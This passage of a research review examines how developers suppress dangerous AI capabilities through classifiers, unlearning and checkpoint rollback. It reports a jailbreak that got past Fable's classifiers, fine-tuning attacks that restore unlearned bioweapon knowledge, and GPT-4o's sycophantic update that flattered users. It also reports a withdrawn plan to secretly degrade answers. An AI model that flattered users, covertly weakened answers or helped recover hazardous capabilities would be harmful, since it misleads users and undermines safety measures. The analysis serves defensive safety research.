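Anthropic maintained that the method had exposed no special capability. It tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration exploit. Anthropic said that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and that the bypass had let through only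 requests within this margin. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company also said that the government had provided no detailed written support for its own position.

Comparing Fable with weaker models is a sensible way to judge the harm, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that yields what other models already offer. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not how much further a more determined attacker could have taken the same method. The company that ran it also had an interest in the result, because it wanted its product back on sale. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That supports the company's account, although the government has not published its own evidence.

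After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's published tests of the Amazon bypass mainly cover how much it added. They provide much less evidence about how many other tasks it might have worked for, which is the point on which the two accounts differ most.

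Anthropic's account is more likely on the available evidence. The examples it described were within reach of much weaker models, and the government restored access after a new classifier was added, with no deeper change. However, AISI's partial success before the launch is a reason to expect more serious bypasses.

### What false alarms cost

Fable's users noticed the false alarms at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the system switched to the weaker model when asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer.

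Another complaint was that Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken Fable's answers to requests about developing leading AI models. Researchers said they could no longer trust their own tests of the model, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling". The day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to reroute these requests openly to Opus 4.8. Open rerouting shows attackers which requests the classifiers catch, but secretly weakening answers would have left all users unsure whether a poor answer was the model's best.

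Anthropic applied its broadest block to biology, rerouting almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. Previously, it had stopped only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. It no longer thought this was enough, because the new model could help well-resourced groups with advanced research that has both medical and military uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

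Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The August 7 update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now help people understand laboratory results and symptoms, and give doctors more support with clinical work. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

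So the two months of work mostly helped people whose questions had never been dangerous. A better classifier helps less when researchers' legitimate requests resemble an attacker's, because the requests differ in who is asking and why. Anthropic vets these researchers and gives them access with relaxed biology safeguards, which brings back the risks of a restricted release.

### Why the developer must keep the weights

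Fable's classifiers removed no capabilities from the underlying model, since Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos 5 by lifting the safeguards. Measured by how much training it takes to restore a capability, this is the most complete case of suppression possible, because it takes none.

The classifiers, like any filter, offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this.

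When testing finds a dangerous capability late in a hosted model's development, a developer that already has a classifier system can write a new policy, generate examples and retrain the classifier within weeks. It can block requests broadly at first and narrow the block later, as Anthropic did with biology. But it has to guard every copy of the model's weights for as long as the capability is dangerous, even after it stops selling the model.

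## Unlearning in a finished model

Refusal training and classifiers leave a dangerous capability in the weights. Unlearning is an attempt to remove it without training a new model. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make it worse at chosen material, while trying to preserve its other abilities. If this fully worked, stolen or downloaded weights would be no more dangerous than those of a model that never had the capability. Most methods have fallen well short, because a little fine-tuning usually restores most of the knowledge.

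### The two-part objective

Unlearning needs forget data and retain data, for example papers on making viruses more transmissible and ordinary encyclopedia articles. The developer adjusts the weights to reduce a single quantity:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget data. The retain loss rises if the model changes on the retain data, and α sets the weight of this second term. The model loses general ability if α is too low and keeps the dangerous knowledge if α is too high.

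Methods differ mainly in their forget loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest, is ordinary training in reverse. Pretraining makes each text in the corpus more probable, while gradient ascent makes each forget text less probable by minimising

forget loss = average of log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to forget text x. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a natural end, and a model that goes through too much of it stops writing coherent text.

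Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts direct preference optimisation, treating each forget text as the worse answer of a pair that has no better one:

forget loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(p(x) / p_old(x)))

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show that each NPO update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2σ(β × log(p(x) / p_old(x))). Here p(x) and p_old(x) are the current and original models' probabilities for the text, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The multiplier starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before. Training therefore puts less weight on text that the model already predicts badly.

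RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with these two losses, which they measured at one layer of the network:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c × u‖²

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

For each token t, h_new is the activity of the model being trained and h_old is that of the original model. The vector u is a random direction that the developer picks once and keeps, and the number c sets the size of the target. In an earlier version, Li and colleagues pushed the activity towards the pattern of a novice in the subject, but they found that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked because it made the activity so large that later layers apparently could not process it.

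This example follows one update in a model whose activity at the chosen layer consists of two numbers instead of thousands. All the figures except α are invented. On a token of forget data, the activity is (1, 2). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8), and the forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61. On a token of retain data, the activity is (3, 1) in both models, so the retain loss is zero and only the forget data affects the first update.

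That update moves the activity on the forget token to (2, 3.2), which lowers the forget loss to about 39. Because the same weights also process harmless text, changing them shifts the activity on the retain token slightly, to (3.1, 1). The retain loss is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α, which Li and colleagues set to 1,200 for one of their models, gives 12. The total loss is now about 51. In the next update, the retain loss moves the harmless activity back towards (3, 1), while the forget loss keeps moving the activity on the forget token away.

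Li and colleagues changed only three layers and tried runs of 150 to 500 updates, so the training is short enough to use when a dangerous capability is found late. Collecting good data on the knowledge to be removed and repeating the safety tests would take a developer longer than the training.

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues could not publish real weapons knowledge, so they instead had experts write questions about precursors of dangerous work, neighbouring topics and components of an attack. The test has 3,668 questions with four options each, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop.

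The team also withheld 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy was similar on these and the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

Li and colleagues used RMU on three open-weight models of the time. The forget data was scientific papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. They did not train on the WMDP questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, where guessing would give 25. The last four columns are scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, or on single subjects within it.

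| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64 → 31 | 44 → 28 | 58 → 57 | 68 → 63 | 52 → 26 | 65 → 45 |
| Yi 34B | 75 → 31 | 50 → 29 | 73 → 71 | 89 → 84 | 57 → 22 | 84 → 46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75 → 34 | 52 → 31 | 68 → 67 | 83 → 81 | 50 → 34 | 80 → 58 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell close to the level of guessing, and scores on general knowledge fell by one or two points. Older methods did much worse. One of them, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's score on hazardous biology only to 59.5% and cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

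Li and colleagues also found early signs that the knowledge was hard to extract. Probes of the treated models' internal activity did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi model to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, while the treated model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. But that test covered only two questions. The team also wrote that because RMU changed only three layers, it may have hidden the knowledge more than removed it. When they fine-tuned a treated model on the cybersecurity forget data, its score recovered.

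### The harmless knowledge that goes too

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores fell sharply in subjects related to the knowledge being removed. The virology questions in MMLU are introductory exam material, and two of the three models scored at about the level of guessing on them. Scores on computer security fell by 20 to 38 points. These are two of the exam's 57 subjects, so they barely affect the average. A developer that reported only the average would miss how much less useful the models had become to medical students and network administrators.

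The choice of retain data explains much of this. Li and colleagues used general encyclopedia text, which leaves neighbouring knowledge unprotected because it contains little information about where harmless virology ends and hazardous virology begins. They had collected harmless biology papers and programming text to use as retain data, but RMU worked better without them because text so close to the forget data retaught the model some of what it had lost.

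Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. They also warned that unlearning in cybersecurity may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They proposed serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Anthropic uses classifiers to make a similar distinction between Fable and Mythos.

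### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

The broadest test of durability comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model from each method's training. Adding one model published by other researchers gave them 65 treated models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back in eleven ways. Five used only prompts, and the other six were tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activity.

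To compare the methods, they calculated a score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

A model scores 1 if its accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls to the level of guessing and it loses no general ability. General ability is a weighted average of two knowledge tests and a conversation test, which counts for half. The table shows the best version from each method, with accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in per cent.

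| Method | After unlearning | After the strongest prompt attack | After the strongest tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
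| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

Circuit breakers, which also serve as a form of refusal training, had the best unlearning score. After tampering, the circuit-breaker model's accuracy was within four points of the original model's accuracy before any attack. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of its gains to tampering, and ELM lost all of them.

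Fine-tuning was especially effective, though no run lasted more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues did not run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never known the material, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from new learning. But new learning can hardly account for gains this large on a test of more than a thousand questions after so little training. All the models were derived from Llama 3 8B, and other models may behave differently. Still, the results agree with Deeb and Roger's finding that fine-tuning on some forgotten facts restores others.

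### Recovery from ordinary text

Fine-tuning can undo unlearning even if nobody intends it to. In an experiment with the names of invented authors, Yoon and colleagues traced this mainly to sentence form.

The researchers scored how similar two questions were in wording, from 0 to 1, by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer one, and subtracting the result from 1. Questions asking for the names of other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, while questions about other facts, such as where the forgotten authors were born, had 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on these other facts about the forgotten authors never brought their names back, however long it lasted. Fine-tuning on questions asking for other people's names brought the forgotten names back after a few updates.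 SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names soonest, but fine-tuning recovered them completely.

Yoon and colleagues examined the treated model's internals to find out why. Questions with the same form as the forgotten ones produced similar internal activity, and training on them changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have. Unlearning seems to have taught the model to avoid completing a certain kind of sentence, without removing the names from the model. Training it to complete such sentences about other authors undid that habit.

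They propose paraphrasing the forget data in many different ways before unlearning. They report that this consistently weakened relearning from harmless data, sped up the forgetting and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. A developer should probably do this because it takes little effort, but it is unlikely to be enough for hazardous science. The forget data in the WMDP experiments were research papers, whose sentences already vary, and the knowledge still came back.

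In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specified only what a model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and trained it to forget everything else. They had the model generate the text to unlearn, reasoning that this text reflects whatever the model knows. They then minimised the text's log-probability, which pushes the model towards treating every possible next token as equally likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical or mathematical examples protected the chosen subject.

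Before any further training, the success rate of two sets of jailbreaks on a small Llama model that kept its medical knowledge fell from just over 50% to 0.3% or less, while average accuracy on medical exams dropped only from 36.7% to 36.1%. When the researchers instead had the same model unlearn a list of harmful examples, plain harmful requests never succeeded, but jailbreaks still worked more than 20% of the time. Part of the new method's protection came from a separate check, outside the model's weights, that replaced answers to forgotten inputs with a fixed refusal.

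Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned a treated model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose to about 40%. Alpaca is not a source of dangerous material, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to comply. The researchers also describe the harmful capabilities as suppressed rather than erased, and they recommend the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

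It also suits only specialised products. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that kept its medical knowledge fell from 71% to under 1% on school mathematics problems and from 44% to 23% on MMLU. A developer of a general-purpose assistant could not accept losses that large.

### Training against tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model to recover the capability, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack is less effective.

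In the tests by Che and colleagues, TAR was the only method that resisted most of the fine-tuning. The strongest attack raised the treated model's score on hazardous biology from 28% to only 36%. But TAR also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, which is why its unlearning score was 0.09. Che and colleagues called its robustness unremarkable because a model that can barely hold a conversation is of little use to an attacker or a customer. RepNoise, another treatment meant to withstand fine-tuning, kept the model fluent, but under attack the model's hazardous biology score rose from 29% back to 65%.

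### Aiming at the minor components

Xiao and colleagues asked why relearning works so quickly. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget data and used principal component analysis to separate it into directions, ranked by how much the activity varies along each. A few directions account for most of the variation. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all made most of their changes along these few directions, and fine-tuning reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%.

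Their mathematical model of the process gives an approximate formula for how much of the change along component k an attacker undoes:

share recovered = 1 − exp(−a × σ_k² × T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activity along that component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and a is a constant. If a × T is 3, a component with a variance of 1 would recover by 95%, and one with a variance of 0.01 by 3%. Dominant components carry features that many texts share, so training on some of the forgotten facts also repairs the model's handling of the rest. Minor components carry details of individual texts, and other texts provide little information about those details. If sentence form is one of the shared features, this would also explain why it matters so much.

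Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the average activity and the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so that training has to act on what remains. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to existing methods and used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning on four fifths of the forgotten facts and measuring accuracy on the other fifth. They combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of the layers thought to store facts away from its original pattern, and CIR, which removes from each weight update whatever is common to many texts.

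| Method | Cybersecurity: after unlearning → after relearning | Biology: after unlearning → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |

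The full combination did far better than the standard methods. After relearning, accuracy on biology was within two percentage points of guessing, and the model's MMLU score stayed within a point of the original. RMU cut the MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5% in the same biology experiment. MCU also helped in two other model families, Gemma and Qwen.

Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone hardly changed the outcome. In cybersecurity, another combination did better still, ending at 28.5% after relearning. It replaced MCU with a technique that looks for weights that can change slightly without disturbing the model's behaviour.

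The test was also small. The forget sets came from 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, so the held-out fifths contained about 41 and 29. A gap of three points on 29 questions could easily be chance. The simulated attacker fine-tuned the model only on short statements of the forgotten facts, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights could train it on large collections of biology papers. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks either. Their results are the best sign so far that unlearning can outlast a standard relearning test, but they do not establish how much training it would take to restore the knowledge.

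### Changing the weights that hold the knowledge

When unlearning leaves knowledge in place, the training may have changed the wrong weights. Researchers could not check this directly, since nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the facts. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a person's details could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

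They then applied three leading unlearning methods and compared the weights that changed with the weights that held the facts. They measured the probability that a weight that held the facts would show more sign of the unlearning than one that did not. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which are supposed to locate knowledge before editing it, scored 0.50. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored between 0.51 and 0.52.

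SimNPO had nonetheless done well when judged by the model's answers. After SimNPO, the smaller model still got 17.7% of the tokens right in the email addresses it was meant to forget, compared with 63.2% after AlphaEdit. A developer that looked only at answers would have concluded that SimNPO had largely worked. SimNPO also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of personal detail targeted.

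For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues tested an ordinary method, gradient ascent with retain data, but let it change only the weights that held the facts. It scored about 0.91 and reduced the email figure to 1.6%, with little damage to general ability. They then fine-tuned all the treated models on details about other people and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten details. Models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex revealed large parts of the forgotten email addresses. Those treated with SimNPO leaked less, and those treated with the restricted method leaked the least, though still some. SimNPO did as well as the restricted method on phone numbers and driving licence numbers.

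So a crude method can work when it acts on the right weights, which suggests that finding them is a large part of the problem. But a developer who finds a dangerous capability late has no list of the weights that produce it. The facts in LACUNA were in a small set of weights because the researchers had put them there, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may spread its knowledge much more widely. A skill such as writing exploits is probably also harder to locate than a single fact such as a phone number.

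### When a hosted model still gains

Suppression is more useful when users can reach a model only through prompts. In the tests by Che and colleagues, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy on hazardous biology by one or two points for five of the eight methods, and by 14 points at most. Unlearning can therefore limit the harm from requests that get past refusals and classifiers, though optimised prompts, or missing facts pasted into a prompt, can still restore some of the capability.

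Li and colleagues designed RMU with hosted models in mind. They respond to the problem of fine-tuning by saying that the company running the model can apply unlearning last, just before deployment. This works for the company's own training, but if customers can also fine-tune the model, the company would have to repeat the unlearning and the tests for every customer's version, or stop offering fine-tuning.

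Unlearning is better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. A developer can assemble papers on enhancing pathogens for the model to unlearn, and most customers will never need that knowledge, although virologists will need access to the original model. Skill at exploiting software flaws is harder to separate from the general programming ability that many customers pay for. WMDP tests knowledge about cyberattacks, so a low score on it would not show that a model could no longer write an exploit.

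A developer that uses unlearning on a hosted model should still test the model by fine-tuning it. Che and colleagues tested 65 models and found that, on 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the capability as the best prompt attack did. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might extract, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

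For an open-weight model, the same result is a reason not to release it. The developer would need a more expensive remedy, such as training a new network on the treated model's answers or retraining from scratch on filtered data.

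## Returning to an earlier checkpoint or leaving out part of the training

A developer that has saved checkpoints can go back to one from before the dangerous capability appeared, then continue training without the data or tasks that produced it. *Learn to Unlearn* (2023), a survey of machine unlearning, describes such rollbacks as a fast way to unlearn because the developer does not have to repeat all of the training. The later the model acquired the capability, the less training the developer has to repeat.

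No developer appears to have published a case in which it found a dangerous capability, returned to an earlier checkpoint and showed that the retrained model lacked that capability. The closest evidence comes from experiments on deleting data from small models, a chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew, and Claude models that Anthropic trained without practice in cybersecurity.

### Finding the stage where a capability appeared

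The developer runs the same capability test on a series of checkpoints to find where the score rises. If there are 64 checkpoints and the score jumps only once, testing the middle one shows which half of the run contains the jump. Repeating this on that half, and so on, finds the jump in about six tests. Real scores are noisy and often climb gradually, so a careful developer would test more checkpoints.

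A pretraining checkpoint has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail test questions even when it has the knowledge to answer them. Before testing, the developer can give each checkpoint the same short instruction training, with no refusals in it. Otherwise the developer may wrongly conclude that post-training added the knowledge, and return to a checkpoint that already has it.

The invented figures below show how often two models write a working exploit at five points in training. Their general coding scores are the same.

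| Checkpoint (invented figures) | Training since the previous checkpoint | General coding score | Exploits, model A | Exploits, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pretraining | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Following instructions | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | Programming tasks | 60% | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | Security tasks | 63% | 34% | 27% |
| 5 | Office and research tasks | 66% | 35% | 31% |

Model A gained most of its skill from the security tasks. Its developer can return to checkpoint 3, skip those tasks and repeat the last stage, though the model would lose perhaps three points of coding ability. Model B's skill grew as its programming improved. Skipping the security tasks would lower its final score by only about five points, and to lower it further, the developer would have to give up the programming training that customers pay for.

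A jump during one stage does not prove that the stage caused it. To check, the developer can briefly continue training from checkpoint 3 twice, once with the security tasks and once without, and compare the results.

### A skill added in post-training

Returning to an earlier checkpoint takes the least work when the dangerous capability comes from a distinct set of post-training tasks, because the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages and the safety tests. To resume a run exactly where it stopped, the developer needs a full checkpoint, which includes the weights and the records of past updates kept by the optimizer, the program that calculates each weight update. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that two models with equal weights can still learn differently if their optimizers' records differ.

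*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint rather than keep the finished model and train it further to behave differently. The researchers used small Qwen models of three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on 1,000 examples of safe answers. They trained another copy on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance first, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies then complied with almost no harmful requests. When the researchers next trained both on harmful examples, the copy with the earlier exposure relapsed faster at all three sizes.

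Yang and colleagues also translated the copies' internal activity before the relapse into the 20 words it most suggested at each point. Across the middle and later layers, the exposed copies' lists included more words for harmful goals and methods, but the largest average difference was only about 0.1 words in 20. The faster relapse is the stronger result, though it concerns willingness to comply and does not show that a skill would leave similar traces. It suggests that later training can hide the effects of earlier training without removing them, a problem that returning to a clean checkpoint avoids.

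### Knowledge absorbed throughout pretraining

Rollback saves much less when the unwanted material is spread through the training data. Abdullah X calculated how much of a run a developer must repeat if m unwanted examples fall at random positions in a single pass through the data. On average, those positions divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal length, and only the first stretch comes before any unwanted example. Even with a checkpoint saved at the ideal moment, the developer must therefore repeat about

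share of training = m ÷ (m + 1)

With one unwanted example, the average is 50%. With 20 it is 95.2%, and with 203 it is 99.5%.

Abdullah X's experiments showed the same pattern. He built a system that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. To delete data, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the first unwanted example and repeats the rest of the run so that the unwanted examples have no effect. On Pythia 2.8B, an open model, all of the roughly 2.8 billion parameters matched those from a separate run of the same procedure. But this test removed a random 5% of the examples, so the system had to start from the beginning and took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. On a smaller model, removing 1% of the examples from late in the run required repeating only 41% of the steps.

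These runs continued the training of existing models on a single processor, and the system works only if the developer set up the records in advance. A developer trying to remove a dangerous capability does not need such an exact match. But a pretraining corpus contains far more than 203 documents about virology, so to avoid them all, the developer would still have to return almost to the start of training and filter the data.

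A partial rollback leaves the model with whatever it had learned by that checkpoint. Suppose a model crosses a biology threshold 60% of the way through pretraining. A checkpoint from just before that point scores below the threshold but already contains most of the relevant knowledge. Further training on harmless text could improve the model's reasoning enough for it to cross the threshold again. A partial rollback makes more sense if the developer added a specialised collection, such as a large set of biology papers, only near the end of pretraining.

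Developers can reduce the retraining needed to leave out data if they prepare before training. Abdullah X describes an older approach called SISA, in which a developer divides the data among separately trained components and then combines the components. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the affected components. A developer that has already trained one large model in the ordinary way cannot adopt SISA after finding a dangerous capability late in development.

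### Using an old checkpoint to correct the finished model

A developer could release the old checkpoint as it is, but it would lose everything the model learned afterwards. To keep the later learning, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, used an old checkpoint to estimate what the unwanted data did to the weights. They fine-tuned a checkpoint from before the model saw the data on that data, and recorded how each weight changed. They then subtracted a multiple of those changes from the finished model:

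corrected weights = finished weights − α × (checkpoint after fine-tuning − checkpoint before)

α controls the strength of the correction. The method works because the old checkpoint has not yet learned the material, so fine-tuning it should show the material's effect more clearly than fine-tuning the finished model would.

In one test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on false documents about well-known people and places, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. The correction raised accuracy back to 64.0%, while NPO, the unlearning method with a built-in brake, raised it only to 48.5%. In another test, they taught OLMo 2 7B about the invented authors in TOFU, then tried to make it forget a tenth of them. The results depended on the checkpoint's age. The table shows how often the model no longer gave the true answer about authors it should forget, and how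 often it gave an acceptable answer about the others.

| OLMo 2 7B | Forgotten authors: true answer gone | Other authors: acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 19% | 94% |
| Corrected with the checkpoint from just before the authors | 84% | 82% |
| Corrected with a checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens older | 78% | 64% |
| RMU, for comparison | 92% | 94% |

RMU did better on both measures, though often by refusing to answer. Rezaei and colleagues were instead aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the documents, and their method did better than RMU by that standard. Neither test involved a dangerous capability. Their method also requires the developer to know which data produced the problem. A developer that used it for hazardous knowledge would still need a relearning test, because the method changes a finished model that has already learned the material.

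### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had finished releasing the update on April 25, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

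The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually. One, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

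OpenAI could roll back quickly because it already had a finished earlier version that it had tested and run for the public, so it did not have to resume training from the middle of a run. The earlier GPT-4o probably had much the same knowledge and skills, so restoring it would have done little about a dangerous capability from pretraining. The episode is a precedent for withdrawing a bad update, and it also shows how hard it can be to trace a change in behavior to one part of training. Four days after starting the rollback, OpenAI still had only an early assessment of how the update's changes had combined.

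### Claude models with less cyber training

Anthropic's recent models provide the closest evidence on leaving a dangerous skill out of training. Anthropic chose what to leave out before or during training, without returning to an earlier checkpoint, but a developer that does return to one and drops the cyber tasks hopes to get a similar model.

The first attempt was Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, shortly after restricting Mythos Preview. During training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them more than its other abilities. The announcement does not describe the method or the size of the effect. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, described the model's cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although its general capabilities had improved. That is consistent with a modest reduction,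 but nobody outside the company can confirm it without a copy trained in the ordinary way for comparison.

Anthropic then left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8, but its cyber scores were still higher than those of Opus 4.7. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws from a description, Anthropic measured 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 78.8% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards off. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Its lead was much larger in writing exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 produced a complete exploit in 1.2% of trials, Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

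Opus 5, released in July 2026, also had no deliberate cyber training but was substantially better still at cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. In the table, OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's test of whether a model can find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints and turn it into an exploit, with about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The Firefox test gives the model 50 kinds of known crash, with five attempts at each. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Anthropic ran all these tests with safeguards off.

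| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: trials with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

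Opus 5 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but was worse at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 completed 98% of the exploits on which it made any progress, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference when it tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, judging the model similar overall to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed one attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On a version of the network with basic defences, which no model had fully solved, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not solve a simulated industrial control system, which only Mythos Preview had done. The Institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it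 had access to them.

The two sets of results may differ because the tests measure different skills. The Institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker mostly has to notice known weaknesses and combine them patiently. A model could learn to do this from ordinary work with software tools. Turning a browser crash into a working exploit takes more specialised techniques, so leaving cyber tasks out of training would probably have a larger effect on that skill.

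### What the missing training explains

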